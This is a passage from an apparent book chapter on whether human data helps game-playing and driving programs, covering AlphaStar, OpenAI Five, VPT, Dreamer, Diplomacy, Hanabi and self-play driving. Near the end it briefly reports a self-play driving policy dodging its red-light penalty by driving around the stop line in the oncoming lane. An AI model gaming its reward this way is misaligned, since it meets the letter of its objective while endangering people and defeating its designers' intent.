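*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives this probability for a program already facing a tree. Such a program would play for about 3.7 billion years, on average, before getting its first log.

The program would not improve in the meantime either. In the simple learning rule described earlier, the push towards an action is proportional to Q − V, the amount by which that action's average reward exceeds the overall average. If the program has never received a reward, Q and V are both zero, so the push is zero too. This is true even if it has attacked a tree 59 times in a row, because that gets no more reward than staring at the ground.

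Developers can show a program how people play, reward it for partial progress, or change the game so that useful steps are easier to find by chance. They can also look for an algorithm that learns more from the same experience. DeepMind and OpenAI tried all of these across StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Minecraft.

### AlphaStar's three uses of human games

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities.

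DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, relied heavily on human play. In *AlphaStar* (2019), a post announcing the final version, DeepMind wrote that a program without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding strategies that work in such a complicated game. Silver, who co-led the project, and Hassabis, who co-authored its technical paper, had both celebrated learning without human knowledge two years earlier.

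Rare rewards were only part of the difficulty. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to get a precise series of choices right over thousands of steps. AlphaStar also had no tree search, which might have shown that aircraft were worthwhile despite the early losses.

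Vinyals and colleagues used human games to get around this in three ways. First, they started from imitation, training a network for each of the game's three races, or factions, to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 winning games by players near the top of the rankings.

The second was a penalty for drifting away from this human-trained policy during reinforcement learning. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p is the current policy and h is the human-trained one, a common form is

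Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / h(a))

This is zero when the policies agree and large when the program often chooses actions that people rarely take. It discourages the program from abandoning a human strategy just because it plays that strategy badly at first.

The third was to give the program build orders to follow. For each human game, the researchers recorded the first 20 buildings and units the player made, plus what the player built over the whole game. In many training games, AlphaStar received one of these records as an input and earned extra reward for matching it. A program rewarded for following a human player's plan to build aircraft gets practice with aircraft even while it is losing. In its matches against people, AlphaStar chose its own plans.

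The drift penalty can also hold a program back. If β is the weight on the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

h(a) × e^(Q(a)/β)

In the earlier example, move A wins 50% of games, B wins 45% and C wins 60%. Suppose the human-trained policy plays C 0.1% of the time and otherwise splits its choices about 70 to 30 between A and B. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty still plays C only 0.3% of the time. With β = 0.01, it plays C 97% of the time. A heavy penalty therefore preserves human habits even when the program has enough experience to estimate the win rates accurately. Vinyals and colleagues kept their penalty throughout training, so AlphaStar may have stayed closer to human play than was best for winning.

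Self-play also needed changes. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only its latest copy may keep cycling through them. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs. The main programs were trained to beat all the others, including earlier versions, while programs called exploiters were trained to find weaknesses. Researchers later used an adversary against KataGo in a similar way, except that AlphaStar could learn from its defeats. DeepMind regularly reset the league's exploiters to the network trained on human games, so those games kept influencing training through the exploiters as well.

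### How much the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data by adding one use at a time.

| Version of AlphaStar | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the drift penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

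On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" computer opponent is rated 418. Without human data, AlphaStar was therefore weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. These ratings use a different formula from those for Go and chess, so the same difference in rating doesn't imply the same expected score.

Starting from human play was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning improved the imitator by 464 points with a penalty for drifting from human strategies, but by only 84 points without it. Without the penalty, the program probably lost many of the strategies it had copied before it learned to use them well.

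The experiment was much smaller than the full project. It used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, left the exploiters out of training, and stopped after 10 billion steps. AlphaStar's training hardware would process that many steps in a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full run. Vinyals and colleagues reported only one rating for each version, so it is unclear whether the one without human data was still improving. The test opponents may also have favoured human data, because their own training began with human games. The experiment shows that human data gave AlphaStar a very large early advantage, but not that the advantage would have lasted.

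The final programs played anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see at once. They ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. The imitators ranked above 84% of active players, with an average rating of 3,699 on the server's scale. Their last training games came from players rated above 6,200, so the imitators were rated about 2,500 points below the players they copied.

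This is the opposite of what happened with the chess model that outplayed its teachers. One likely reason is that mistakes build up over thousands of actions. A small error puts the imitator in a situation strong players rarely reach, so their games give it little guidance and it then makes a larger error. Reinforcement learning lets a program practise in the situations its own mistakes create. It raised AlphaStar's average rating by about 2,350 points, which supports the imitation-ceiling claim.

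AlphaStar finished among the best human players, while AlphaZero, which learned without human games, went far beyond them. AlphaStar's three final programs had an average rating of about 6,050, compared with about 6,335 for Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and said that AlphaStar did not feel superhuman. A supporter of the human-start claim could cite this difference, but DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed and view, and no StarCraft program trained without human games came close to it in these experiments. Diego Schwimer, another professional, found its play so unusual that he wondered how much of the game professionals had explored, so starting from human games had not confined it to familiar strategies.

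### OpenAI Five and the hand-designed reward

OpenAI took a different approach with Dota 2. Its program, OpenAI Five, started from random play and learned through self-play (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one "hero", who gains gold and experience during the game. A typical game lasts 45 minutes, so a program that acts 7.5 times a second makes about 20,000 decisions. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned.

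OpenAI Five did not learn by copying human games. Those games influenced its training only through a script that varied the items heroes carried and drew on what people usually buy. But its designers used their own knowledge of the game to assign values to events that players generally consider good or bad, and the program learned from these as well as from winning and losing.

| Event | Reward |
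|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying one of the enemy's first towers | 2.25 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 |
| Spending one second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

A program receives these rewards within seconds of a useful action, such as killing a monster for its gold, when it might otherwise have to wait 45 minutes for feedback. All of them except the reward for winning are multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. A barracks destroyed after 40 minutes is therefore worth 6 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.8, and winning counts for relatively more. The designers also subtracted the other team's average reward, so that a team gained nothing from events that helped both sides equally.

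People made other decisions for the program. Scripts chose which items heroes bought and which abilities they improved, and controlled the courier that delivers items. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once.

The designers also helped the program explore. A powerful monster called Roshan killed early versions so reliably that they learned to avoid it, and they would have kept avoiding it even after becoming strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that the program sometimes met a weak Roshan and discovered that killing it was worthwhile. This fix relied on the designers already knowing that Roshan was worth killing. AlphaStar had the same problem with aircraft, which DeepMind solved with human examples.

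OpenAI thus replaced human data with built-in knowledge in OpenAI Five's reward, scripts and training games. These contained much less human expertise. A table of about 20 reward values defines progress but not how to achieve it, whereas 971,000 recorded games contain whole strategies.

Berner and colleagues did not test how much the final program depended on this knowledge, but in a smaller experiment they rewarded a program only for winning. It learned much more slowly, yet reached a rating of 155 on the TrueSkill scale, where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A program that followed hand-written rules had about 100, and the version that beat Team OG had 254. The researchers were surprised that it learned so well without the other rewards. Dota may be easier to begin than StarCraft because computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base whatever the heroes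 do, which helps to bring even a badly played game to an end. The program also still had scripts that bought sensible items for it.

The hand-designed rewards could also misdirect training. While fixing a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the change raised the number of wins but barely affected the total of the hand-designed rewards. They also tested the penalty for leaving one's part of the map, which was meant to stop all five heroes from crowding together, and found that it brought little benefit. A program that learns from such rewards can be limited by its designers' idea of good play, even if it has never seen a person play. If the built-in-knowledge claim is right, this limit should matter more as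 computing power grows, but OpenAI did not repeat the win-only experiment at full scale.

### VPT: learning Minecraft from video

Minecraft allows a closer comparison, because researchers have given very different programs the same task, finding a diamond. A player starts with nothing and must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, mine and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

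VPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from videos posted online. The videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the video before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later video shows the action's result. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

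Imitation alone taught the network to chop trees and swim, but it rarely made a crafting table, which players need for most tools. The network averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it never made a wooden tool.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They trained for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or 22 years of play, and compared different starting points.

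| Starting point | How far the program got |
|---|---|
| Random weights | almost no reward; no reliable collection of logs |
| Imitation of online video | iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, then imitation of videos of early play | diamonds in almost 20% of games |
| The same as the last, but without a drift penalty | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People trying to make a diamond pickaxe found diamonds within ten minutes in 15% of games, so the best version was about as good as people at finding them. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people.

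The drift penalty mattered even more here than in AlphaStar. The network had been trained on examples of people smelting iron and could probably smelt it occasionally if it had ore and a furnace. At the start of reinforcement learning it never had them, so smelting earned nothing, while chopping trees earned a reward in almost every game. Without the penalty, the network got better at chopping trees and lost the later skills before it got far enough to use them.

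### DreamerV3: no human data

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that DreamerV3, a program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what the program will see and what reward it will get after each action. It then practises inside the model, in imagined sequences of about 15 steps, and uses a value estimate to account for later rewards. MuZero also plans with a learned model, but it learns to predict only rewards, values and moves. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct what is on the screen, so it learns from every frame, including the many that bring no reward. When Hafner and colleagues removed different learning signals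 on 14 other tasks, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal.

The program also adjusts how much it explores. It receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and it scales down large rewards but leaves small ones unchanged. When rewards are rare, the bonus strongly influences the program to keep trying new things. Once it finds rewards regularly, they count for more.

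All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, equivalent to about 58 days of play. Each run took nine days on a single graphics processor. At the end of training, the program still found a diamond in only 0.4% of 30-minute games. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that the program took around nine days of continuous play to find one, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert.

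DreamerV3 also played an easier version of Minecraft than VPT. It could make a tool with a single action, while VPT had to open menus and drag items with the mouse. It received a list of what it was carrying, and a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in a game. Hafner and colleagues changed how blocks break, because a program that chooses actions partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed. This removed the obstacle behind the one-in-a-billion-billion odds of getting a log.

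PPO, a standard method closely related to the one Baker and colleagues used, averaged a score of 5.1 in the easier game, or about five of the 12 items. Baker and colleagues' run from random weights had about 140 times as much experience in the harder game but never learned to collect logs reliably. The changes that made the game easier probably account for much of the difference, and they are themselves a form of built-in knowledge.

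The algorithm mattered too. DreamerV3 scored 9.1 under the same conditions as PPO, and none of the three other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tried found a diamond. A better algorithm therefore did not need the human data that PPO would have needed in this version of the game.

### Dreamer 4: only recorded play

Dreamer 4, by contrast, learned entirely from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from its paid players, without practising in Minecraft (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The researchers wanted a method suited to robots, which can do damage if they learn by trial and error in the real world.

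Dreamer 4 learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved by reinforcement learning inside the model. A penalty kept it from drifting far from the imitated policy. It used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. People still specified the goals, because the rewards came from events marked in the recordings, such as obtaining an item, and in tests the program pursued items in the order set by a fixed list.

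Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, learned from the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after practicing in the world model than it did after imitation alone, especially on the items that were hardest to get. This is good evidence for the imitation-ceiling claim, because the program played better when it learned from rewards as well as from the same human recordings.

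| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | about 70,000 hours of online video and 1,962 hours of recorded play | none | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| Practice in the game | about 22 years | about 58 days | none |
| Controls | mouse and keyboard | simplified crafting and block breaking | mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a test game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
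| Games with a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used a hundredth of VPT's data. They count the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found online, but OpenAI trained VPT on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the true figure is about a twenty-eighth. They also compare Dreamer 4 with VPT before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, VPT was by far the most successful of the three, although it also used far more computing. Its imitation stage alone took 720 graphics processors about nine days.

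Dreamer 4 also used human data to learn how the game responds to actions, which neither AlphaStar nor VPT's imitation stage did. The model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when it was given the players' actions for only 100 hours of the recordings as when it was given all of them, so most of what it needed was footage of the game. A person playing inside the finished model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat.

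But a world model learned from recordings is likely to be least reliable in situations the recordings rarely show, as MuZero's was for unfamiliar ways of playing. If a good strategy depended on something no player had tried, Dreamer 4 would have to predict the result without an example, and its drift penalty would discourage the attempt. DreamerV3 can try the action in the game and learn from the result. A later edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, which also learn from large amounts of human data before reinforcement learning improves them.

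### What this means for the human-start claim

In StarCraft and in VPT's version of Minecraft, the programs that started from human play were far ahead when training stopped. Supporters of the human-start claim expect an early lead, but they also expect a program without human data to catch up, and a program that almost never earns a reward can't. Human data was valuable here because it got the programs into situations where they could start to learn.

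DreamerV3 shows that the same task may or may not require human data, depending on the learning algorithm, the rewards and how hard the controls make the first steps. DeepMind's remark that a system would have "almost no chance" in StarCraft without prior knowledge may therefore apply only to the methods of 2019.

Dota 2 offers some evidence that a program's starting point can do lasting harm, although in this case the starting point did not come from human data. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, OpenAI changed the game and the network more than 20 times, each time carrying over what the program had already learned. It then trained a new program, Rerun, from random weights in the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower strength despite a long period of further training.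 Rerun also had better settings throughout, so what OpenAI Five had learned earlier may not explain the whole difference.

It is still an open question whether human play can leave a similar handicap in these games. DreamerV3 can find diamonds in Minecraft without human help, which makes the controlled comparison described earlier practical in that game.

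## Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving: acting among people

In StarCraft II and Minecraft, human data led programs to rewards they would otherwise have missed, and better algorithms can reduce the need for such data. A program that acts among people may need human data for another reason. Its best action depends on what those people will do, and practice against copies of itself may not reveal this.

### Games where self-play is safe without human data

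In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average result when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses y. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value v and a pair of strategies x* and y* such that

u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y, and u(x, y*) ≤ v for every x.

This pair is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy if the other doesn't change theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. No opponent can beat this strategy on average.

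Equilibrium strategies from different sources also produce the same result when paired. Suppose one program learns x* in self-play, while another, trained elsewhere, learns y′ from a different equilibrium. The first strategy earns at least v against any opponent and the second concedes at most v, so the result is exactly v. The guarantee of at least v also holds against a person, so a program that has reached an equilibrium doesn't need to know how people play.

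This guarantees only that the program will not do worse than v. A program that studied a weak opponent's habits might do better. Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, which is why an adversary could beat KataGo.

The guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they receive nothing. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The table shows the payoffs for three of the levers.

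| | Partner pulls A | Partner pulls B | Partner pulls J |
|---|---|---|---|
| You pull A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| You pull B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| You pull J | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Any lever is an equilibrium if both players choose it, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, so it always gets the full reward when paired with a copy of itself. Two programs from separate training runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better with lever J, the only one of its kind, but self-play does not favor it.

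If most people happened to pull lever C, a program could not infer this from the payoffs and could learn it only from people. The philosopher David Lewis called such a regularity a convention, meaning a self-sustaining solution to a coordination problem with several possible solutions (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, 2026).

Games with more than two players sometimes pose the same difficulty, but self-play has worked well in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. According to *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), strategies learned in self-play carry over to new opponents if the game is close to a set of separate two-player contests.

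### DORA: strong at Diplomacy, but only in the right company

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, even if that unit belongs to a different player, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Two players who want to attack a third therefore have to choose the same plan, often from several equally good ones. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from past moves.

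*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that Facebook trained from random weights. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so good ones are very hard to find by exploration. DORA took actions that already looked good, randomly changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and kept the best variation. This made the program clearly stronger than sampling from all legal actions did.

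DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and its average score was 78% after a correction for luck. It had trained without human games or rewards for partial progress. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it, so DORA was still far from an equilibrium.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA on the seven-player game and compared it with SearchBot, which had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. They also tested a program that started from human games and then improved by self-play. In each test, one program played against six copies of another. A win scores 100%, and in a draw the score depends on how many supply centres each player holds. Equally good players would average 14.3%.

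| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | second DORA run | 7.5% |
| second DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |
| human start, then self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| human start, then self-play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | human start, then self-play | 2.2% |

SearchBot and DORA each scored below average among six copies of the other. If DORA were simply weaker, SearchBot should have done well among the DORAs. The two DORA runs also each did badly among copies of the other. They are even better evidence that conventions matter, because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points.

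The human-start claim depends on being able to rank programs by strength, but in Diplomacy the ranking changes with the other players. Against six copies of SearchBot, the program that started from human games scored more than three times as much as DORA, but it scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA. People presumably play more like SearchBot than like DORA, so starting from human games was an advantage for playing with people.

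### Diplodocus and the human anchor

A human start did not prevent the program from drifting away from human play as training continued. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a permanent anchor. Their program, Diplodocus, first trains a policy τ to imitate people. During self-play, each player then chooses a policy π to maximise

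average reward − λ·KL(π‖τ)

where KL measures how far π has moved from τ. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, but mainly to help with exploration, whereas Diplodocus uses it to predict people and coordinate with them.

When λ is large, the penalty outweighs the reward and the program copies people, including their mistakes. As λ shrinks, reward matters more, and at zero the method becomes ordinary self-play. In a simplified version of the calculation, each action's probability is proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ). The formula has the same form as with AlphaStar's penalty, but here Q(a) is the average reward against the other players' current policies.

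Suppose two allies can attack from the north or the south. They earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and people choose north 80% of the time. If the partner begins by choosing at random, both sides have the same average reward, so the program follows the anchor and chooses north 80% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so in the next round north earns 0.8 on average and south 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the program then chooses north more than 99.9% of the time. With λ = 10, it stays at about 81%, and the allies still choose different sides in almost a third of their attempts. Without a penalty, the choice of side depends on chance, and about half of all training runs would settle on south, which people rarely choose.

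So a small penalty is enough to select the human convention from several that work equally well, but too weak to preserve a human habit that clearly loses. When Diplodocus plans, it draws each player's λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it models some as playing much more like typical people than others. It then usually picks its own move using the smallest value.

The researchers tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against the imitation policy.

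| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The margins are also too wide to separate it clearly from BRBot, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

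Another test helps separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of starting from human data. Among a varied group of programs, DORA averaged 13%, and a version that began with human games but had no anchor averaged 15%. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%, although all of these programs had the same network architecture. Starting from human data gave little lasting benefit on its own because self-play gradually replaced the human conventions, whereas the anchor preserved them.

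Full Diplomacy adds private negotiation, where the case for human data is strongest. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program trained only with copies of itself would almost certainly not invent English. Meta's Cicero, announced in *Science* in November 2022, combined a planner related to the one in Diplodocus with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner chose moves and predicted those of other players, and the language model wrote messages that fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

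### Hanabi and Overcooked

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, but in the card game Hanabi everyone is on the same side. Players build five coloured stacks of cards numbered from 1 to 5. Each can see the other players' cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand.

Self-play can turn these hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that a hint about blue cards, for example, might come to mean "play your leftmost card". An agent that uses such a code plays well with a copy of itself but confuses any other partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that even training runs that reached similar scores could learn very different conventions.

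Experienced people use conventions too. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) tests whether a partner's choices convey more than the literal content of the hints. For each card played, it calculates the chance of failure given only that literal content and the visible cards, then compares this with how often such plays failed. In games between people on a public website, failures were 26.2 percentage points less common than the literal content predicted. On average, 5.3% of their plays failed. If they had always chosen the card that looked safest from the literal content, 15.6% would have failed.

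Researchers have tried to find partners suited to people without using human data. The method of Hu and colleagues, other-play, is still a form of self-play, but it randomly relabels parts of the game that are interchangeable, such as the colours in Hanabi. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the score of two partners and φ for a random relabelling. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of

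J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Under other-play, a code in which "blue" means "play the leftmost card" fails, because the partner may have learned it with a different colour. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine levers that pay 1 but not the tenth, which pays 0.9, so other-play learns to choose the tenth. In Hanabi, programs trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners than ordinary self-play programs did, and they also did better with people in preliminary tests.

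A program trained to avoid arbitrary codes doesn't necessarily learn human ones. Siu and colleagues (2021) paired people with an other-play program and with one that followed hand-written rules. Both kinds of team scored similarly, but people preferred the rule-based partner. Off-belief learning, another method that uses no human games, first trains a program to interpret past actions almost literally, then adds further levels of interpretation. Fukushima and colleagues found that the gap between predicted and actual failures grew from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The higher-level programs' choices therefore conveyed more than their literal content, but this doesn't show that the programs followed human conventions.

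Designers can also supply some of the missing knowledge. When people played Hanabi with one of three hand-designed programs, their plays were about equally risky whichever program they had, if the hints are taken literally. But the plays failed 34.4% of the time with a program that did not reason about intentions, and as little as 14.4% of the time with one that chose hints to prompt a particular action.

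Training on human writing does not guarantee a shared convention either. In an example from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two language models played a small version of Hanabi with a single life. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that marked two cards as 1s, one of which an earlier hint had already marked, and meant its partner to play the newly marked card. GPT 5.2 assumed, as many human players would, that hints point only to useful cards, and played the card marked earlier. That card was a duplicate, so the play failed.

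Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen, shows a similar problem in physical movement. Carroll and colleagues (2019) found that programs trained by self-play did badly with people. A program trained with copies of itself acts as if its partner will move as it would, so the two may block each other when a person takes another route. Training with a partner that imitated people worked better.

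Two years later, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get the same benefit without human data. They trained many programs separately by self-play and saved copies from different stages of training, so some were skilled and others clumsy. They then trained a new program to cooperate with all of them. It worked better with people than either a self-play program or one trained with an imitator, and people preferred it. A kitchen has few useful ways to divide the work, so a varied group of programs may happen to cover most of what people do, but such a group is unlikely to include programs that use English by chance. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such methods had succeeded in simplified settings but had not proved competitive with people in large cooperative games.

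### Learning to drive without human drivers

Driving also depends on conventions, but self-play has produced good results in it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without any recorded human driving. One network controlled all the road users, from lorries to pedestrians, with up to 150 in each simulated world. The network drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

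The policy then beat the best earlier systems on three independent benchmarks, although it had not trained on any of them. The scores below are out of 100. The Waymax score is a combined measure that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised.

| Benchmark | Other road users | Self-play policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | rule-based cars and scripted events | 92 | 83 |
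| nuPlan (Val14) | cars driven by a formula, replayed pedestrians | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | cars on recorded paths, with speeds set by a formula | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The policy was trained without examples of human driving, yet it performed well in Waymax. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five of them.

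But none of the benchmarks contains a person who can react. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, but a formula then controls the other cars' speed to keep a safe gap from whatever is ahead. Such a car can brake for the policy, but it can't misjudge what the policy is about to do or expect it to follow a local custom. The scenarios in these two benchmarks also last only 8 to 14 seconds.

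In a longer test, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. All the other drivers in that test were copies of the policy with settings adjusted for safe driving, so the test was like pairing a Hanabi program with itself.

The designers also built in much of what the policy might have learned from human data. They rewarded it for reaching a destination, staying in lane and moving forward, and penalized it for collisions, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. They varied the weight of most of these rewards and penalties from driver to driver, so the policy practiced among both cautious and reckless drivers. Some simulated drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles or braked for no reason. The designers kept red lights to ten seconds or less, because a policy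 that values early rewards more than late ones might learn to run a long red light.

If designers leave a rule out, self-play may not rediscover it. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a smaller policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with similar rewards but none for giving way at junctions. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, both controlled by the policy. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the line that marks who should yield, the outcome changed in only one case. The policy had found its own way to share a junction, which worked as long as every car used it. The same policy sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

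Designers can add more rewards to correct such behaviour. *SHRED* (2026), for example, describes a system that still uses no human demonstrations but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards. Designers can instead use an anchor like the one in Diplodocus. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving as its anchor, because rewards for reaching a goal safely can still produce unnatural acceleration and overly sharp manoeuvres.

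### Skill or knowledge of habits?

An experiment with very little human data helps show what such an anchor contributes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies with about 63 years of simulated experience and a simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Some policies also had an anchor trained on recordings of human drivers. The researchers then placed each policy among replayed human traffic and counted the collisions it caused.

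| Training | Human driving used | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

The first imitator's results show that thirty minutes of human driving was far too little to teach the skill, but anchoring the self-play policy to the same data cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds. The anchored policy kept larger gaps and yielded more often at junctions. It also left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%, so its overall success rate stayed at about 97%.

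The policy probably learned more from the human recordings than just other drivers' habits, because collisions also fell, from 1.0% to 0.2%, when it drove among its own copies. The simple reward had encouraged it to hurry. It finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average without an anchor and 6.4 seconds with one. The recordings therefore also contained information about how people want a car to drive that the reward left out.

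The replayed drivers could not react either, so tests with people are still needed. Even so, in both driving and Diplomacy, self-play supplied most of the skill, while human data mainly supplied people's conventions and, in driving, some of their preferences. Experiments with Go could not have revealed the need for human data, because in a two-player zero-sum game a sufficiently good strategy works against anyone. The human-start claim is misleading for programs that have to cooperate with people, because a program that loses information about how people behave can get worse at its task even as it gets better at playing with itself.

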